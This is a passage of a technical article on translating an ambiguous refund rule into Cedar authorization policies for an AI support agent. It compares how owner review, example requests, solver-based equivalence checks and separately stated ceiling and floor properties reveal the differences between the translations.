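Under this policy, a manager has to issue the refund. That resembles the example that AWS's David Richardson gave VentureBeat, in which the agent passes any customer who is owed more than $100 to a human. But the handbook may mean that a manager only has to approve the refund, which the agent then issues. The last condition would become:

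```
unless {
  context has managerApproved &&
  context.managerApproved
}
```

The sentence also doesn't say whether $100 is the limit for one refund or for all refunds on an order. For the latter, the "when" condition has to include earlier refunds:

```
when { resource.refunded + context.amount > 100 }
```

The table shows how the three versions decide four requests. The last column combines the total with a manager's approval.

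| Request | Manager issues | Manager approves | Manager approves, by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper-7 refunds $150 with approval | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| A manager refunds $150 without approval | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Helper-7 refunds $60 after an earlier $60, without approval | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Helper-7 refunds $100 without approval, with no earlier refund | Allow | Allow | Allow |

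All three versions pass checks like AgentCore's if the schema contains the fields they use. The shop has four main ways to find out which version it wants.

AWS recommends that the document's owner compare each policy with the sentence it translates, and says validation can't replace this judgment. An owner who knows that "principal" means whoever issues the refund would soon notice that the first version requires a manager to issue it. This comparison is less likely to reveal something both texts leave out. Neither the handbook nor the first two versions mention earlier refunds, so nothing prompts the reader to think of them.

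Readers may judge policies better when they have a specific request to consider. In the AutoCedar study, 14 people saw requests alongside anonymous extracts from two sets of policies, and in 82 of 98 answers they said AutoCedar's policies handled the request better. These answers show which policies people preferred, not how many errors they would have caught alone.

**Deciding example requests.** The owner can fill in the table's decisions without reading any Cedar, and a program can compare the answers with the policy's. The answers in the first two rows show whether the manager issues the refund or approves it. This method finds only the differences that the examples test. For example, a test call in AWS's *policy integration* requests a $750 refund, which should be denied. This call detects a missing limit but not one that is a dollar too low. Good examples include the exact limit, an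 amount just above it, a negative amount and a request with missing data. The shop can rerun them after every change.

**Comparing two translations with a solver.** The shop can have two models translate the sentence separately, or ask one model for a second reasonable reading. If *A* and *B* are the results, the solver searches for a request that only one of them allows:

```
∃x :  (A allows x and B denies x)
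      or (B allows x and A denies x)
```

"Less than 500" and "500 or less" differ on only one whole-dollar amount, 500. For the first two versions of the manager rule, the solver would return a request like one of the first two in the table, so nobody has to think of an example beforehand. The owner would only have to say whether the shop should allow the request. But if both translations treat $100 as the limit for a single refund, the solver reports that they are equivalent, and the question about totals never comes up. Two models trained on similar text may well make the same assumption.

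**Stating properties separately.** The finance department might require a manager's approval before refunds on any one order total more than $100. Checking the first two versions of the policy against this ceiling shows that both allow the two $60 refunds. The support team might add a floor, that an agent can always refund $80 on an undisputed order with no earlier refunds. Floors are needed too, because a policy that refuses everything satisfies any ceiling. A few floors describing ordinary medical work would probably have exposed the problems in the medical policies before anyone replayed a run.

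The properties should come from people who know what the company wants to prevent and what work has to get done, not from the model that wrote the policy. If the same model writes both the policy and the properties from the same sentence, it can misread the sentence the same way twice, and the proof will still succeed. AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies passed for a similar reason.

It is easier to remove the ambiguity before translation. AWS advises authors to give the exact boundary of a limit, name what it applies to, and state whether a rule concerns an attempt or a completed action. The shop's sentence could become: "If a refund would bring the total refunded on an order above $100, a manager must first approve that refund. The agent may then issue it." This version needs a running total, which the shop's software or Dogwood must supply. It also leaves open whether managers may approve refunds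 they issue themselves.
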